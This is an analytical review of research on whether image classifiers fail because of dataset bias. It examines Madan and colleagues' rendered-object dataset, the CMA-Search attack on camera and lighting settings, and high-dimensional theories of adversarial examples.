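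New photographs would solve this in principle, but each object would have to be photographed with many cameras and lights. Madan and colleagues note that vision transformers need millions of training images, and that it is hard to keep texture, viewpoint and lighting unrelated to the category in the real world. Nearly 6,000 people worked on ObjectNet, yet it has only about a ninth as many images as the rendered dataset.

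### The rendered images

Madan and colleagues chose 11 categories of objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, including chairs, guitars, pianos and cars. They used 40 models in each category and rendered each model 1,000 times, for a total of 440,000 images. They gave every object the same plain material and kept the background constant, so only the object's shape, the camera and the lights differ between images. A network therefore could not recognize a piano by its black lacquer or an aeroplane by the sky behind it.

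Ten numbers describe the camera. Three give its position and three give the *look-at point* at which it aims, which decides where in the frame the object appears. Three more form the *up vector*, which sets how far the picture tilts, and the last is the *field of view*, the angle that the lens takes in. Each light has 11 numbers. The program drew all of them uniformly from these ranges:

| Setting | Numbers | Range |
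|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 3 | Distance of 0.5 to 8 units from the centre, in any direction |
| Camera look-at point | 3 | Depends on the camera's position |
| Camera up vector | 3 | −1 to 1 for each number |
| Field of view | 1 | 35° to 100° |
| Light position | 3 per light | Distance of 1 to 8 units from the centre, in any direction |
| Light look-at point | 3 per light | Same rule as for the camera |
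| Light size | 2 per light | Height and width of 0.1 to 5 units |
| Light colour | 3 per light | 0 to 1 each for red, green and blue |

Each scene has one, two, three or four lights, with equal probability. A scene with $n$ lights takes $10+11n$ numbers to describe, which is 21 for one light and 54 for four.

To pick a camera position, the program draws a distance $r$ and three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from the same bell curve centred on zero. It then places the camera at

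$$r\,\frac{(X,Y,Z)}{\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+Z^2}},\qquad r\sim\mathrm{Unif}(0.5,\,8).$$

The joint density of three such bell curves depends only on the distance from the centre, so every direction is equally likely. The camera is therefore below a chair as often as above it.

The rule for the look-at point is less clear. As written, it multiplies each camera coordinate by 0.3 to set the range of the corresponding look-at coordinate, so a camera on one of the three axes always aims straight at the centre, while other cameras can place the object off to one side. Several example images that Madan and colleagues print with their settings do not fit this rule, so the program probably used a somewhat different one. The exact rule does not affect the match between training and test images, because the same program produced both.

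### Accuracy

Madan and colleagues trained seven networks on these images and tested them on 40,000 new ones covering the whole range of settings. Both test sets use newly sampled cameras and lights. One has the 440 training objects, and the other has ten new objects per category.

Four of the networks are convolutional: a ResNet18 trained from scratch, a ResNet18 pretrained on other images, and two designs that make networks more stable under shifts, one by Zhang and one by Chaman and Dokmanić. The other three are transformers: ViT, the standard vision transformer; DeiT, a variant meant to need less training data; and a version of DeiT also trained on another network's outputs.

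| Network | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 70% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 70% |
| Anti-aliased network (Zhang) | 82% | 74% |
| Truly shift-invariant network (Chaman and Dokmanić) | 80% | 72% |
| ViT | 58% | 59% |
| DeiT | 63% | 64% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 65% |

Guessing would be right 9% of the time. The accuracies are averages over randomly drawn images, so the in-distribution error rates on the training objects were 18% to 42%. These results are also evidence against a lack of shift invariance as the main cause, because the two networks designed for stability under shifts did better than ResNet18 but still mislabelled about one picture in five.

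The amount of error that even sampling removed is harder to estimate. Alcorn and colleagues found that a pretrained network mislabelled 97% of random poses, whereas ResNet18 mislabelled 25% here. But choosing among 11 categories is much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, and the objects and renderers also differed. A fair comparison, which Madan and colleagues did not make, would train the same networks on a skewed version of the rendered dataset, for example one with only upright objects seen from the front, and test them on the same images. Madan and colleagues conclude that unbiased data and shift-invariant designs are necessary but not sufficient for coping with changes of camera and light. Their experiment supports the claim that these are not sufficient, but it did not test whether they are necessary.

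Unfamiliar shapes explain little of the error. The convolutional networks were 5 to 8 points less accurate on new objects than on the training objects, and the transformers were no less accurate. Madan and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had not overfitted by memorizing their training images. However, testing on new objects only shows whether a network has memorized particular shapes, and the networks could also have memorized particular combinations of camera and light.

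Accuracy on the training images would help to settle this, but neither the 2021 nor the 2023 version reports it. If ResNet18 labelled nearly all its training images correctly but only 75% of new ones, it probably had too few images to learn from. If it labelled only about 75% of its training images correctly, the problem would lie more in its design or training procedure than in a lack of images.

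A shortage of images is a likely cause for the transformers, since 440,000 is far fewer than the millions that Madan and colleagues say they need. Pretraining ResNet18 on other images did not make up for such a shortage. It raised accuracy by one point on the training objects and not at all on new ones.

### Where the errors fall

The settings of every test image are known, so Madan and colleagues could plot the camera settings of the misclassified ones. For ResNet18's errors on cars, their main example, they plotted camera positions, look-at points and up vectors as dots in space, and fields of view as a histogram. They found no clear pattern, and report the same for other categories and networks, including pianos and guitars with the anti-aliased network.

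Madan and colleagues contrast this with human vision, which has particular difficulty with unusual viewpoints and upside-down objects. Abbas and Deny found that networks trained on web photographs also have trouble with such views. If uneven training views cause this pattern, sampling views evenly should remove it, and as far as the plots show, it does. The error map therefore supports dataset bias as an explanation of where errors fall, although Madan and colleagues present it as part of their case against dataset bias. The remaining errors are evidence against dataset bias as a full explanation, because they occur even though no range of views was missing or rare in training.

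The plots can only reveal strong patterns. If the categories are equally common, about 3,600 of the 40,000 test images show cars, and at its average error rate ResNet18 would mislabel about 900 of them. Suppose it mislabelled 28% of cars seen from below and 22% of cars seen from above. The plot would then have about 510 dots in the lower half and 400 in the upper half, a difference that is easy to miss in a three-dimensional cloud printed on a flat page. Madan and colleagues judged the plots by eye and did not report error rates for separate regions.

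Plotting each setting separately also hides patterns that depend on two settings together. An object looks smallest when the camera is far away and has a wide field of view, so errors on very small objects would be spread over two plots. The paper reports no pattern for light conditions either, but its plots cover only the camera.

### What "unbiased" means here

The rendered dataset has no dataset bias in the usual sense, because the same rules apply to the training and test images and to every category. Madan and colleagues also describe the camera and light settings as evenly distributed, but that is a separate claim, and whether it is true depends on what one measures.

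For example, the program samples distance evenly between 0.5 and 8 units, but an object's size in the picture is roughly proportional to one divided by the distance. With the field of view fixed, the largest size is therefore 16 times the smallest, and the midpoint of the size range corresponds to a distance of only 0.94 units. About 6% of the cameras are closer than that, so the other 94% show objects in the smaller half of the size range. Sampling evenly by size would be just as even, but it would produce a very different set of pictures.

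The up vector has a similar problem. Its three numbers each run from −1 to 1, so the vector's tip can lie anywhere in a cube. A cube extends further towards its corners than towards the middle of its faces, which makes diagonal directions more common. When the camera looks along one axis at an object standing along another, pictures tilted by 45° are twice as common as upright ones. The bell-curve method the program uses for camera positions would have avoided this.

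Neither quirk creates a mismatch between training and test images, since both have the same unevenness, and neither makes any tilt or distance in the range extremely rare. But they do weaken the claim that the networks were trained equally on every view. "Unbiased" also doesn't mean representative of ordinary use. People seldom see a piano from underneath, so a dataset that shows one from below half the time would count as biased for a classifier meant for holiday photographs.

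#### How densely the images cover the settings

Even sampling also does not mean that a network has trained on something close to every test image. Cutting each of the ten camera ranges in half gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of halves, slightly more than the 1,000 pictures of each object. In other words, the pictures amount to about two values per setting, since

$$1000^{1/10}\approx 2.$$

If all combinations are equally likely, random sampling leaves about 38% of them without a picture. Pooling the 40 objects in a category gives 40,000 pictures, enough to cover just under three values per setting. With one light added, the scene has 21 settings, and splitting each setting's range in half gives about two million combinations.

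This count makes the coverage look somewhat thinner than it is. Madan and colleagues describe the relation between settings and images as one-to-one, but lengthening the up vector or moving the look-at point further along the camera's line of sight leaves the image unchanged. The camera therefore has seven independent settings: three for position, two for aim, one for tilt and one for field of view. That raises the figure from 2 to about 2.7 values per setting.

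The training images also cover some settings well individually. With 1,000 random camera directions, the nearest training view of the same object is on average only about 3° away. If the tilt must match too, the average distance grows to about 14°, assuming all tilts are equally likely. Coverage becomes very sparse only when distance, aim, field of view and lighting must also match. How much this matters depends on the network, since one that has learned to handle distance and direction separately does not need training images of every combination of the two.

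Adding images collected by the same method makes errors from sparse coverage rarer but does not remove dataset bias. Training on more images rendered by the same rules would show how much of the 18% to 42% error comes from a lack of examples, but the 2021 and 2023 versions report accuracy on rendered images for only one size of training set. Madan and colleagues write that the real problem "runs far deeper" than biased data, but their accuracy figures do not rule out the simpler possibility that the networks needed more examples.

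#### Pictures that nobody could recognize

The sampling rules also allow some very difficult pictures. At distance $d$ with field of view $f$, the camera sees a strip of width

$$w=2d\tan(f/2).$$

The view is about 0.32 units wide for the nearest camera with the narrowest lens and 19 units wide for the farthest camera with the widest lens. Madan and colleagues say they chose the ranges by trial so that objects would be completely visible without being too small. An object cannot meet both conditions at the two extremes, because one that just fits into the narrowest view takes up only a sixtieth of the width of the widest.

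Lighting can hide an object as well. The program places the lights without regard to where the camera is, so each one has an even chance of being on the far side of the object. With one to four lights, all of them are on the far side in

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}\right)=\tfrac{15}{64}$$

of the scenes, or 23%. In these pictures the camera sees mostly the shaded side. People can name many objects from their outline alone, but the outline of an untextured bed seen from below might not be enough.

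The 2021 and 2023 versions include no test of people on the same pictures, and the abstract of the 2025 version mentions none. The error map's comparisons with human vision are based on earlier studies that used other images.

The networks' scores set an upper limit on the unavoidable error. The anti-aliased network was right on 82% of pictures of the training objects, so an ideal classifier would be wrong on at most 18% of them. ViT was wrong on 42%, so at least 24 percentage points of its error were avoidable. ResNet18 was wrong on 25%, so at least 7 points were avoidable. On the new objects, the best network was right 74% of the time, so at least 15 of ViT's 41 points of error and 4 of ResNet18's 30 were avoidable. A human baseline could raise these minimums considerably. If people could name the object in 95% of the same pictures of training objects, at least 20 of ResNet18's 25 points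 of error would be avoidable.

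## Searching inside the training distribution for errors

Average accuracy does not show how close a network's errors are to the images it gets right. *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) introduced CMA-Search to measure this distance. The method looks for an error near a correctly classified image, and all three versions of the paper use it.

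If a classifier also makes errors on views inside the evenly sampled range, dataset bias does not easily explain them, because those views were no rarer in training than the original view.

### How the search works

CMA-Search is based on the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a general method for minimizing a function by trial and error. For camera settings, it goes through these steps:

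1. Draw a random scene, render it and check that the network labels it correctly. Call the scene's ten camera numbers $\mu$.
2. Draw $\lambda$ new sets of camera numbers from a normal distribution, a bell-shaped cloud centred on $\mu$.
3. Render a picture for each set and run the network on it. If the network gets one wrong, stop and record that picture.
4. Otherwise, rank the pictures by the network's confidence in the correct category, from lowest to highest.
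5. Move $\mu$ towards the settings with the lowest confidence, and stretch the cloud in the directions that lowered it.
6. Return to step 2, and give up after 15 rounds.

Standard CMA-ES draws the new settings from $\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2C)$. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the cloud and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape, which is round at the start. Write $x_{(i)}$ for the settings in place $i$ of the ranking. In simplified form, the update in step 5 uses the best $k$ of them:

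$$\mu'=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,x_{(i)},\qquad C'=(1-c)\,C+\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,(x_{(i)}-\mu)(x_{(i)}-\mu)^{\top}.$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and are larger near the top of the ranking, and $c$ controls how quickly the shape changes. The full method also records the steps from earlier rounds.

Suppose a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a chair. Raising the camera slightly lowers its confidence to 80%, while moving the camera sideways makes no difference. In the next round, the search tries camera positions that are higher on average and more spread out vertically than sideways. After several rounds, it may reach a height at which "table" gets the highest score.

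The light search works the same way, with the camera fixed. An experimenter can also restrict the search to a few settings, such as the three coordinates of the camera's position.

CMA-Search stops at the first error it finds, which could be an isolated point, whereas ViewFool looks for a broad region where the network usually fails.

#### Why not follow the gradient?

Most attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, which measures how a slight change in each input would affect the network's error. Madan and colleagues tried this, which was possible because their rendering program, Redner, is differentiable, but they found few errors inside the training distribution. They attribute this to the small number of settings. An attack on pixels can make thousands of tiny changes whose effects on the network's scores add up, while an attack on ten camera settings has far fewer effects to combine.

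Sudden changes in the image are another likely obstacle to gradient-based search. When a chair's leg disappears behind its seat, the gradient just before that moment does not predict the change. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (Venkatesh, 2023) alternated gradient steps with CMA-ES, a trial-and-error search method, to search over pose, lighting and materials. The combination outperformed existing methods, so gradients can still help when trial and error gets the search past the jumps.

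Trial and error becomes slow when there are many numbers to adjust. According to *DFO for adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026), researchers had somewhat neglected methods without gradients for this reason. The matrix $C$ has only 55 different entries for ten camera settings, but it would have about 11 billion if there were one setting for every colour value in a 224 × 224 picture.

### Attack rates and distances

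The table gives the results from the 2023 version. The attack rate is the share of searches that found an error, and the distance is the average change in settings between the starting image and the misclassified one, as a percentage of the settings' range.

| Network | Camera: attack rate | Camera: distance | Light: attack rate | Light: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
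| ResNet18, pretrained | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

Madan and colleagues present ResNet18's 71% and 42% as their main results and repeat them in the abstract of the 2025 version. Both percentages apply only to images that the network labelled correctly at the start. ResNet18 labels 75% of random images correctly, and the camera search finds no error for 29% of those, so about 22% of random images are both correctly labelled and stable. The figure is 45% for the anti-aliased network and 9% for ViT.

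Rendering is slow, so Madan and colleagues used only 20 starting images at a time and averaged over 10 repeats. If every repeat used new images, each rate comes from 200 starts. The standard error of a rate $a$ is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{200}},$$

or 3.2 percentage points for ResNet18's camera rate. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 65% to 77%. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers is far too large to be chance. The 8-point gap between the two networks designed for stability under shifts is not, and neither are the differences among the transformers.

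#### How small the changes are

An average change of 1.83% may be larger than it sounds, because each coordinate of the camera's position can range from −8 to 8. If the percentage refers to those 16 units, the camera moved by about 0.29 units. Moving that far sideways turns the view by about 4° for a camera at the average distance from the object, and by about 10° for a camera only 1.7 units away.

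In the 2021 version, Madan and colleagues print the camera settings for four pairs of pictures, all taken from between 1.6 and 1.9 units away. Based on these settings, the camera moved around the object by about 1°, 2°, 3° and 12° in the four pairs. It also aimed at a slightly different point each time, which moved the object within the frame. Madan and colleagues call such changes subtle, which is fair for the smaller ones, but people can easily see a 12° turn. Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 version tests whether people notice the changes or can still name the object afterwards.

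The average distances can also overstate how far away the nearest error is, because the search stops at the first error it finds and a closer one may exist. But the averages leave out the starting images for which the search failed, 29% of the total for ResNet18, and the nearest errors to those images are probably further away. The distances also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1.33% for ResNet18 compared with an average of 1.83%.

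#### Uncertainty about the light results

The light rates are lower than the camera rates for every network, and the changes are larger. This may be because moving a light doesn't change the object's outline. A program also rescaled each picture's pixel values to the same average and spread before the networks received it, so simply dimming all the lights would make little difference, and the errors must come mainly from changes in colour, direction or shadow.

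All seven light rates are higher in the 2023 version than in the 2021 version, by an average of about 10 percentage points, although the camera rates are identical. The largest change is for the anti-aliased network, whose rate doubled from 20% to 40%. If both versions used 200 starts, chance would almost never produce so large a difference, so something in the procedure probably changed. The anti-aliased network coped best with light in the 2021 version, but the truly shift-invariant network did in the 2023 version. The 2021 version is also inconsistent about distances. Its abstract gives a change of less than 11.6% for lighting, while its main text gives less than 5% for the light's position and uses 11.6% for the point at which the camera aims.

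### Small shifts compared with camera movements

The 2021 version also compares the search with ordinary shifts of the picture to test whether a lack of shift invariance explains the failures. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which Madan and colleagues found no error nearby.

| Network | Shifts within the picture | Camera search | Light search (2021 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
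| ResNet18 | 82% | 29% | 67% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 80% | 42% | 77% |
| Anti-aliased network | 90% | 55% | 80% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 96% | 47% | 76% |
| ViT | 47% | 15% | 46% |
| DeiT | 47% | 15% | 59% |
| DeiT, distilled | 59% | 14% | 48% |

The truly shift-invariant network kept its answer for 96% of images under shifts, but for only 47% when the search made small camera movements. This is good evidence that aliasing in the downsampling layers is not the main cause of the camera errors, at least in the convolutional networks. The transformer results are less informative because shifts alone made ViT and DeiT fail on more than half of the images they had labelled correctly.

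Designing networks for shift invariance may still help against camera movements. Both networks designed this way withstood the camera search more often than the plain ResNet18, which did so for only 29% of images. But pretraining alone raised that share to 42%, so networks can also improve without these designs.

Besides bringing new surfaces into view, a camera movement can change an object's size or stretch it. Even turning the camera on the spot does more than slide the object across the frame. A camera that projects a scene onto a flat picture stretches objects near the edges. An object at an angle $\theta$ from the centre of the view appears longer in the outward direction than across it by a factor of

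$$\frac{1}{\cos\theta}.$$

This factor is 1.56 at the edge of the dataset's widest view (100°) but only 1.05 at the edge of its narrowest (35°). A network whose output is completely unaffected by shifts can therefore still give a different output when the camera points in a different direction, especially with a wide lens.

The two kinds of change have no common scale, which weakens the comparison. A shift is described by only two numbers, its vertical and horizontal distances, while the camera search can adjust ten and favors changes that lower the network's confidence. Part of the difference between 96% and 47% may come from this extra freedom. A stricter comparison would match shifts and camera movements by how much they change the picture.

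### Whether the errors stay inside the distribution

These errors are relevant to dataset bias only if the misclassified pictures belong to the training distribution. This is easy to check for rendered images, which belong if all their settings lie within the stated ranges. The algorithm that Madan and colleagues print does not enforce these ranges, although they say that constraints in the search guarantee it. The algorithm draws new settings from an unbounded normal distribution and accepts any misclassified picture without checking its settings.

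The check may be in the program rather than in the printed summary. In the notes to their code, Madan and colleagues say that they modified pycma, the software library that runs CMA-ES, for their search. Documentation for the library published by Tessl, a software company, lists several ways to keep each number between a lower and an upper bound. Another attack based on CMA-ES does include the bounds in its printed algorithm. In Ruan (2025), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, each sampled number $z$ becomes

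$$A\tanh(z)+B.$$

Since $\tanh(z)$ always lies between −1 and 1, the result can never leave the interval from $B-A$ to $B+A$.

A missing check on the camera's distance would make little difference. Starting distances run from 0.5 to 8 units, and an average-sized movement could leave that range only from the roughly 8% of starts that lie within 0.29 units of either end.

The look-at point, where the camera aims, is a bigger concern. In the four image pairs that Madan and colleagues print, all twelve look-at coordinates of the starting images are positive, and none exceeds 0.3 times the camera's distance from the centre. This suggests that the program drew each coordinate between zero and that limit, which differs slightly from the published rule. After the search, one coordinate is 0.97, above the inferred limit of 0.55, and another is −0.03. If this guess about the rule is right, two of the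 four misclassified images lie outside the training distribution, one of them by a wide margin.

Four examples are too few to estimate how often this happened, and the guess about the rule may be wrong. A simple way to settle the matter would be to repeat the search and count only errors whose settings are all in range. This question does not affect the average accuracies, because the program drew the test images by the same rules as the training images.

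### Photographs

The search needs a new picture for each camera setting, but a photograph shows only one. For ImageNet, Madan and colleagues used a *view synthesis* model, which estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. Their model represents the photograph as a stack of partly transparent layers at different depths, and near layers shift further than distant ones when the camera moves. The model can move the camera in three directions but cannot rotate it or change the lens or lighting.

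With this model, CMA-Search found errors for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and for CLIP, OpenAI's network trained on images and captions. In Madan and colleagues' examples, the networks confused a macaque with a baboon, a rifle with a flute, a chair with a table and a tractor with a lawn mower. The 2021 and 2023 versions give no attack rate for ImageNet, so they show that such errors exist but not how common they are. Macaques and baboons also look alike, and a network that scores the two almost equally could switch its answer after almost any change to the image.

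The view synthesis model was another possible source of errors. It had not been trained on ImageNet and sometimes produced blurred images, which Madan and colleagues removed before presenting the results. Fainter distortions could have remained, and a search for low confidence would tend to find them. Madan and colleagues call these images only approximately in-distribution. Garcia (2023) notes that attacks meant to stay among natural images have to rely on such approximations.

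The 2025 version adds CO3D, which *Common Objects in 3D* (Reizenstein, 2021) describes as 1.5 million frames from nearly 19,000 videos of objects from 50 categories. CO3D shows each object from many sides and includes the camera's position for each view, so it suits a search over viewpoints better than ImageNet does. Madan and colleagues report that their findings extend to this collection. But people filmed the videos while walking around the objects, so some camera heights and distances are much more common than others. An error could fall on a view that is rare in the collection, so dataset bias is harder to exclude than with evenly sampled renderings.

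Videos can also show how often small changes matter when nobody is searching for errors. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time*, Shankar (2021) tested more than 47 image classifiers on similar frames from the same video. All of them did worse under a strict measure that penalizes errors on neighbouring frames, and median accuracy fell by 16% on one set of videos and 10% on another. These drops are large but well below CMA-Search's attack rates, as expected, because the camera and objects in a video move without regard to the network's weaknesses. Blur and moving objects may also account for some of the drop.

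### Ordinary test error as an explanation

ResNet18 mislabels 25% of random pictures, so a search that tries many pictures is bound to find some of these errors. This makes its 71% attack rate weaker evidence that the network is unusually fragile near the images it gets right.

These errors are easier to find by chance than those in most work on adversarial examples. Rendering about four random scenes is enough to find an error by ResNet18. By contrast, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* describes errors caused by imperceptible pixel changes, the more familiar kind of attack, as ubiquitous but basically impossible to find by chance. Garcia also connects attacks to ordinary mistakes, noting that an attacker who uses only natural images can exploit the model's generalization error, meaning its errors on new images from the same source.

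The attack rates fall as average accuracy rises. Across the seven networks, accuracy on the training objects has a correlation of −0.95 with the camera attack rate and −0.90 with the light attack rate. Among the four convolutional networks, the more accurate a network is, the lower its camera attack rate. The three transformers have the lowest accuracies, and their camera attack rates are all 85% or 86%. Seven networks of two main types are a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the search mainly found ordinary test error.

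#### A comparison with scattered errors

A simple model gives a baseline. Suppose that a network errs on a share $e$ of all pictures and that errors are scattered independently, so that a picture next to a correct one is as likely to be wrong as any other. The chance that $n$ new pictures include at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.25$ and $n=10$, the model predicts an attack rate of 94%. The usual rule for CMA-ES is to draw $4+3\ln d$ samples per round, rounded down, where $d$ is the number of settings, so ten pictures is a single round for ten camera settings.

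| Network | Error on random pictures | Predicted attack rate after 10 pictures | Measured camera attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 25% | 94% | 71% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 24% | 94% | 58% |
| Anti-aliased network | 18% | 86% | 45% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 20% | 89% | 53% |
| ViT | 42% | over 99% | 85% |
| DeiT | 37% | 99% | 85% |
| DeiT, distilled | 36% | 99% | 86% |

All seven measured rates are lower than predicted, even though the search could continue for up to 15 rounds and steered towards low confidence. Errors and correct answers therefore each cluster in regions of similar settings rather than occurring independently, as Alcorn and colleagues found for object poses.

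A rough calculation shows how strong this grouping is. With ten pictures per round, a search that never succeeds renders 150 pictures. If each picture had the same chance of being an error, a chance of less than 1% would produce an attack rate of 71%. This is only a rough average, because some starting images lie much closer to errors than others, but it is far below ResNet18's overall error rate of 25%. The network is much more reliable near a picture it labels correctly than on a random picture.

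The search finds many errors close to correctly classified images, and Madan and colleagues write that the space of camera and light settings is filled with them. But with error rates of 18% to 42%, we would expect many such errors even if networks were reasonably stable under small changes. The attack rates therefore add little to the evidence that the average accuracies already gave against dataset bias as the explanation.

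#### Evidence that stability is a separate property

One comparison suggests that the search measures something besides average accuracy. Pretraining raised ResNet18's accuracy on the training objects only from 75% to 76% but lowered the camera attack rate from 71% to 58%. With 200 starts for each network, that 13-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The pretrained network makes about as many errors, but they seem to lie further from its correct answers or in more compact regions. If the ten repeats reused the same 20 images, though, the gap could easily be due to chance.

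A control experiment would help separate how common errors are from how well the search finds them. It would render the same number of pictures near the same starting images, but draw them at random without ranking them or moving the cloud. If random sampling found nearly as many errors at the same distances, the attack rate would mostly reflect how common errors are nearby. If it found far fewer, the errors would be rare ones that only a directed search is likely to reach. Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 version reports this control for images. Madan and colleagues have released their code and rendered dataset, so other researchers could run it, but no independent group appears to have published a replication.

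The number of pictures per search matters as much as the attack rate. If a classifier were right on 99% of pictures and its errors were scattered independently, a search of 150 pictures would find at least one error 78% of the time. Attack rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if each search covered the same number of pictures.

Attacks would be more informative on networks that almost never make mistakes on ordinary examples. Finding an error close to most correct images would then be surprising, provided that the search was short or that random sampling rarely found one. None of the seven networks trained on rendered objects was accurate enough for this test. Madan and colleagues came closer with simple numerical data, attacking networks that were right on more than 99% of new examples.

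## Theories of why errors lie close to correctly classified images

A classifier can be right on more than 99% of randomly drawn examples and still have an error near almost every one of them. In the earlier case of a camera circling an object, this happened only if the errors were spread evenly around the circle. When many numbers describe each example, errors can be close to almost every example even if they are all in one region. The count of these numbers is the *dimension* of the data, and several theories of adversarial examples, including the one Madan and colleagues favoured in 2023, start from the geometry of high dimensions. None of these theories requires a mismatch between training and test images, so if one of them accounts for the errors, dataset bias is not needed to explain them.

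### Errors on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The network must classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Training and test points come from the same uniform distribution, and perfect classification is possible because a point's distance from the centre determines its class.

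A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no mistakes on 20 million new points. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by following the gradient from a random starting point, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step so that any error they found was in-distribution. On the inner sphere, the errors were on average only 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

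Their theorem links this distance to the error rate. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, $d$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, and $n$ the dimension. Up to a constant factor, which their simulations put close to one,

$$d\le\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative function of the standard bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$ means that 99% of the curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations.

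The proof uses an *isoperimetric inequality*, which identifies the shape of a given size that has the smallest surrounding region. Of all error regions of the same size, a round cap is furthest from the other points on average, so no classifier with the same error rate can have a greater average distance to its errors. A cap covering 1% of an ordinary sphere reaches about 11° from its pole, but in 500 dimensions it reaches 84°. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.045. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever pole we choose, and a cap must extend almost that far to contain 1% of them. The average distance to the cap is then about 0.10.

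Reducing the error rate raises the bound on distance only slowly. At one error in 10 million points, the bound is still 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, their distance was about the maximum possible under the theorem, so the errors were not unusually close for their number.

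The effect depends on the number of dimensions. The same search found no errors in networks trained on data with 10 to 90 dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it found errors at an average distance of about 0.7. Gilmer and colleagues note that a failed search does not prove that there are no errors.

A simpler network shows where such errors can come from. Its boundary between the two spheres is an ellipsoid, which in suitably rotated coordinates $z_i$ has the equation

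$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1.$$

The network classifies every point correctly if all its coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, they all did. With a million training points, most did not (325 of the 500 were outside the range according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption), yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. On a typical point, the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. The network mislabels a point that lies mostly along one badly fitted axis, but random sampling almost never produces such a point. A shortage of training data caused these errors, even though the training set had no bias.

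Errors on this task are avoidable even in high dimensions. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that compares distances between points and remains correct when the input changes slightly, although standard networks become harder to make robust as the dimension grows.

### What the other theorems assume

Real images do not lie evenly on spheres, and related theorems make different assumptions about them.

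| Theorem | Assumed data | What lies near most examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points spread evenly over spheres | An error on the same sphere |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Images that a smooth function makes from bell-curve numbers | An image from the distribution that gets a different label |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes with limited density on a sphere or cube | A point with a different label, possibly outside the distribution |

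Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns $d$ random numbers, each from a standard bell curve, into an image. These *latent* numbers could stand for properties such as the features of an object or its illumination. If no class takes up more than half the distribution, the share of images whose label changes when the latent numbers move by a distance of $t$ or less is at least

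$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-t^2/2}.$$

For $t=2$ this comes to 83% for any classifier. A vector of $d$ latent numbers typically has length about $\sqrt d$, so a movement of 2 is tiny with 10,000 numbers, where the length is about 100, but very large with ten, where it is about 3.2. The generator must also be smooth for a small latent change to produce a small change in the picture. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision withstands small changes, smooth generators with many latent numbers cannot be a correct model of natural images.

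Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image as a point in a cube, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each pixel value. They assume that the density of a class never exceeds some limit $U$, where $U=1$ means that the class fills the cube evenly. If the classifier gives a class no more than half the cube, a random image from that class is either misclassified or within a distance $\varepsilon$ of another label with a probability of at least

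$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For $U=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, this exceeds 99.9%. But images of one category fill very little of the cube. If each of the 784 pixels in a small digit image varies over only half its range, $U$ is at least $2^{784}$, and the theorem gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 9.3, a third of the cube's diagonal.

Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged images of digits to show that more pixels do not by themselves make images more vulnerable. Replacing every pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the dimension. The change needed to fool every possible classifier exactly doubles, but so does the image's length as a vector, so the ratio between them stays the same. They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 pictures of nearly the same dimension and found the CIFAR-10 classifiers far easier to attack. They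 attribute the difference to how widely the images of a class are spread out.

Measurements on digits also do not rule out better classifiers. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits but is on average 6.59 away from a random digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so its error rate did not force them to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the geometry of spheres alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, since real data may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension.

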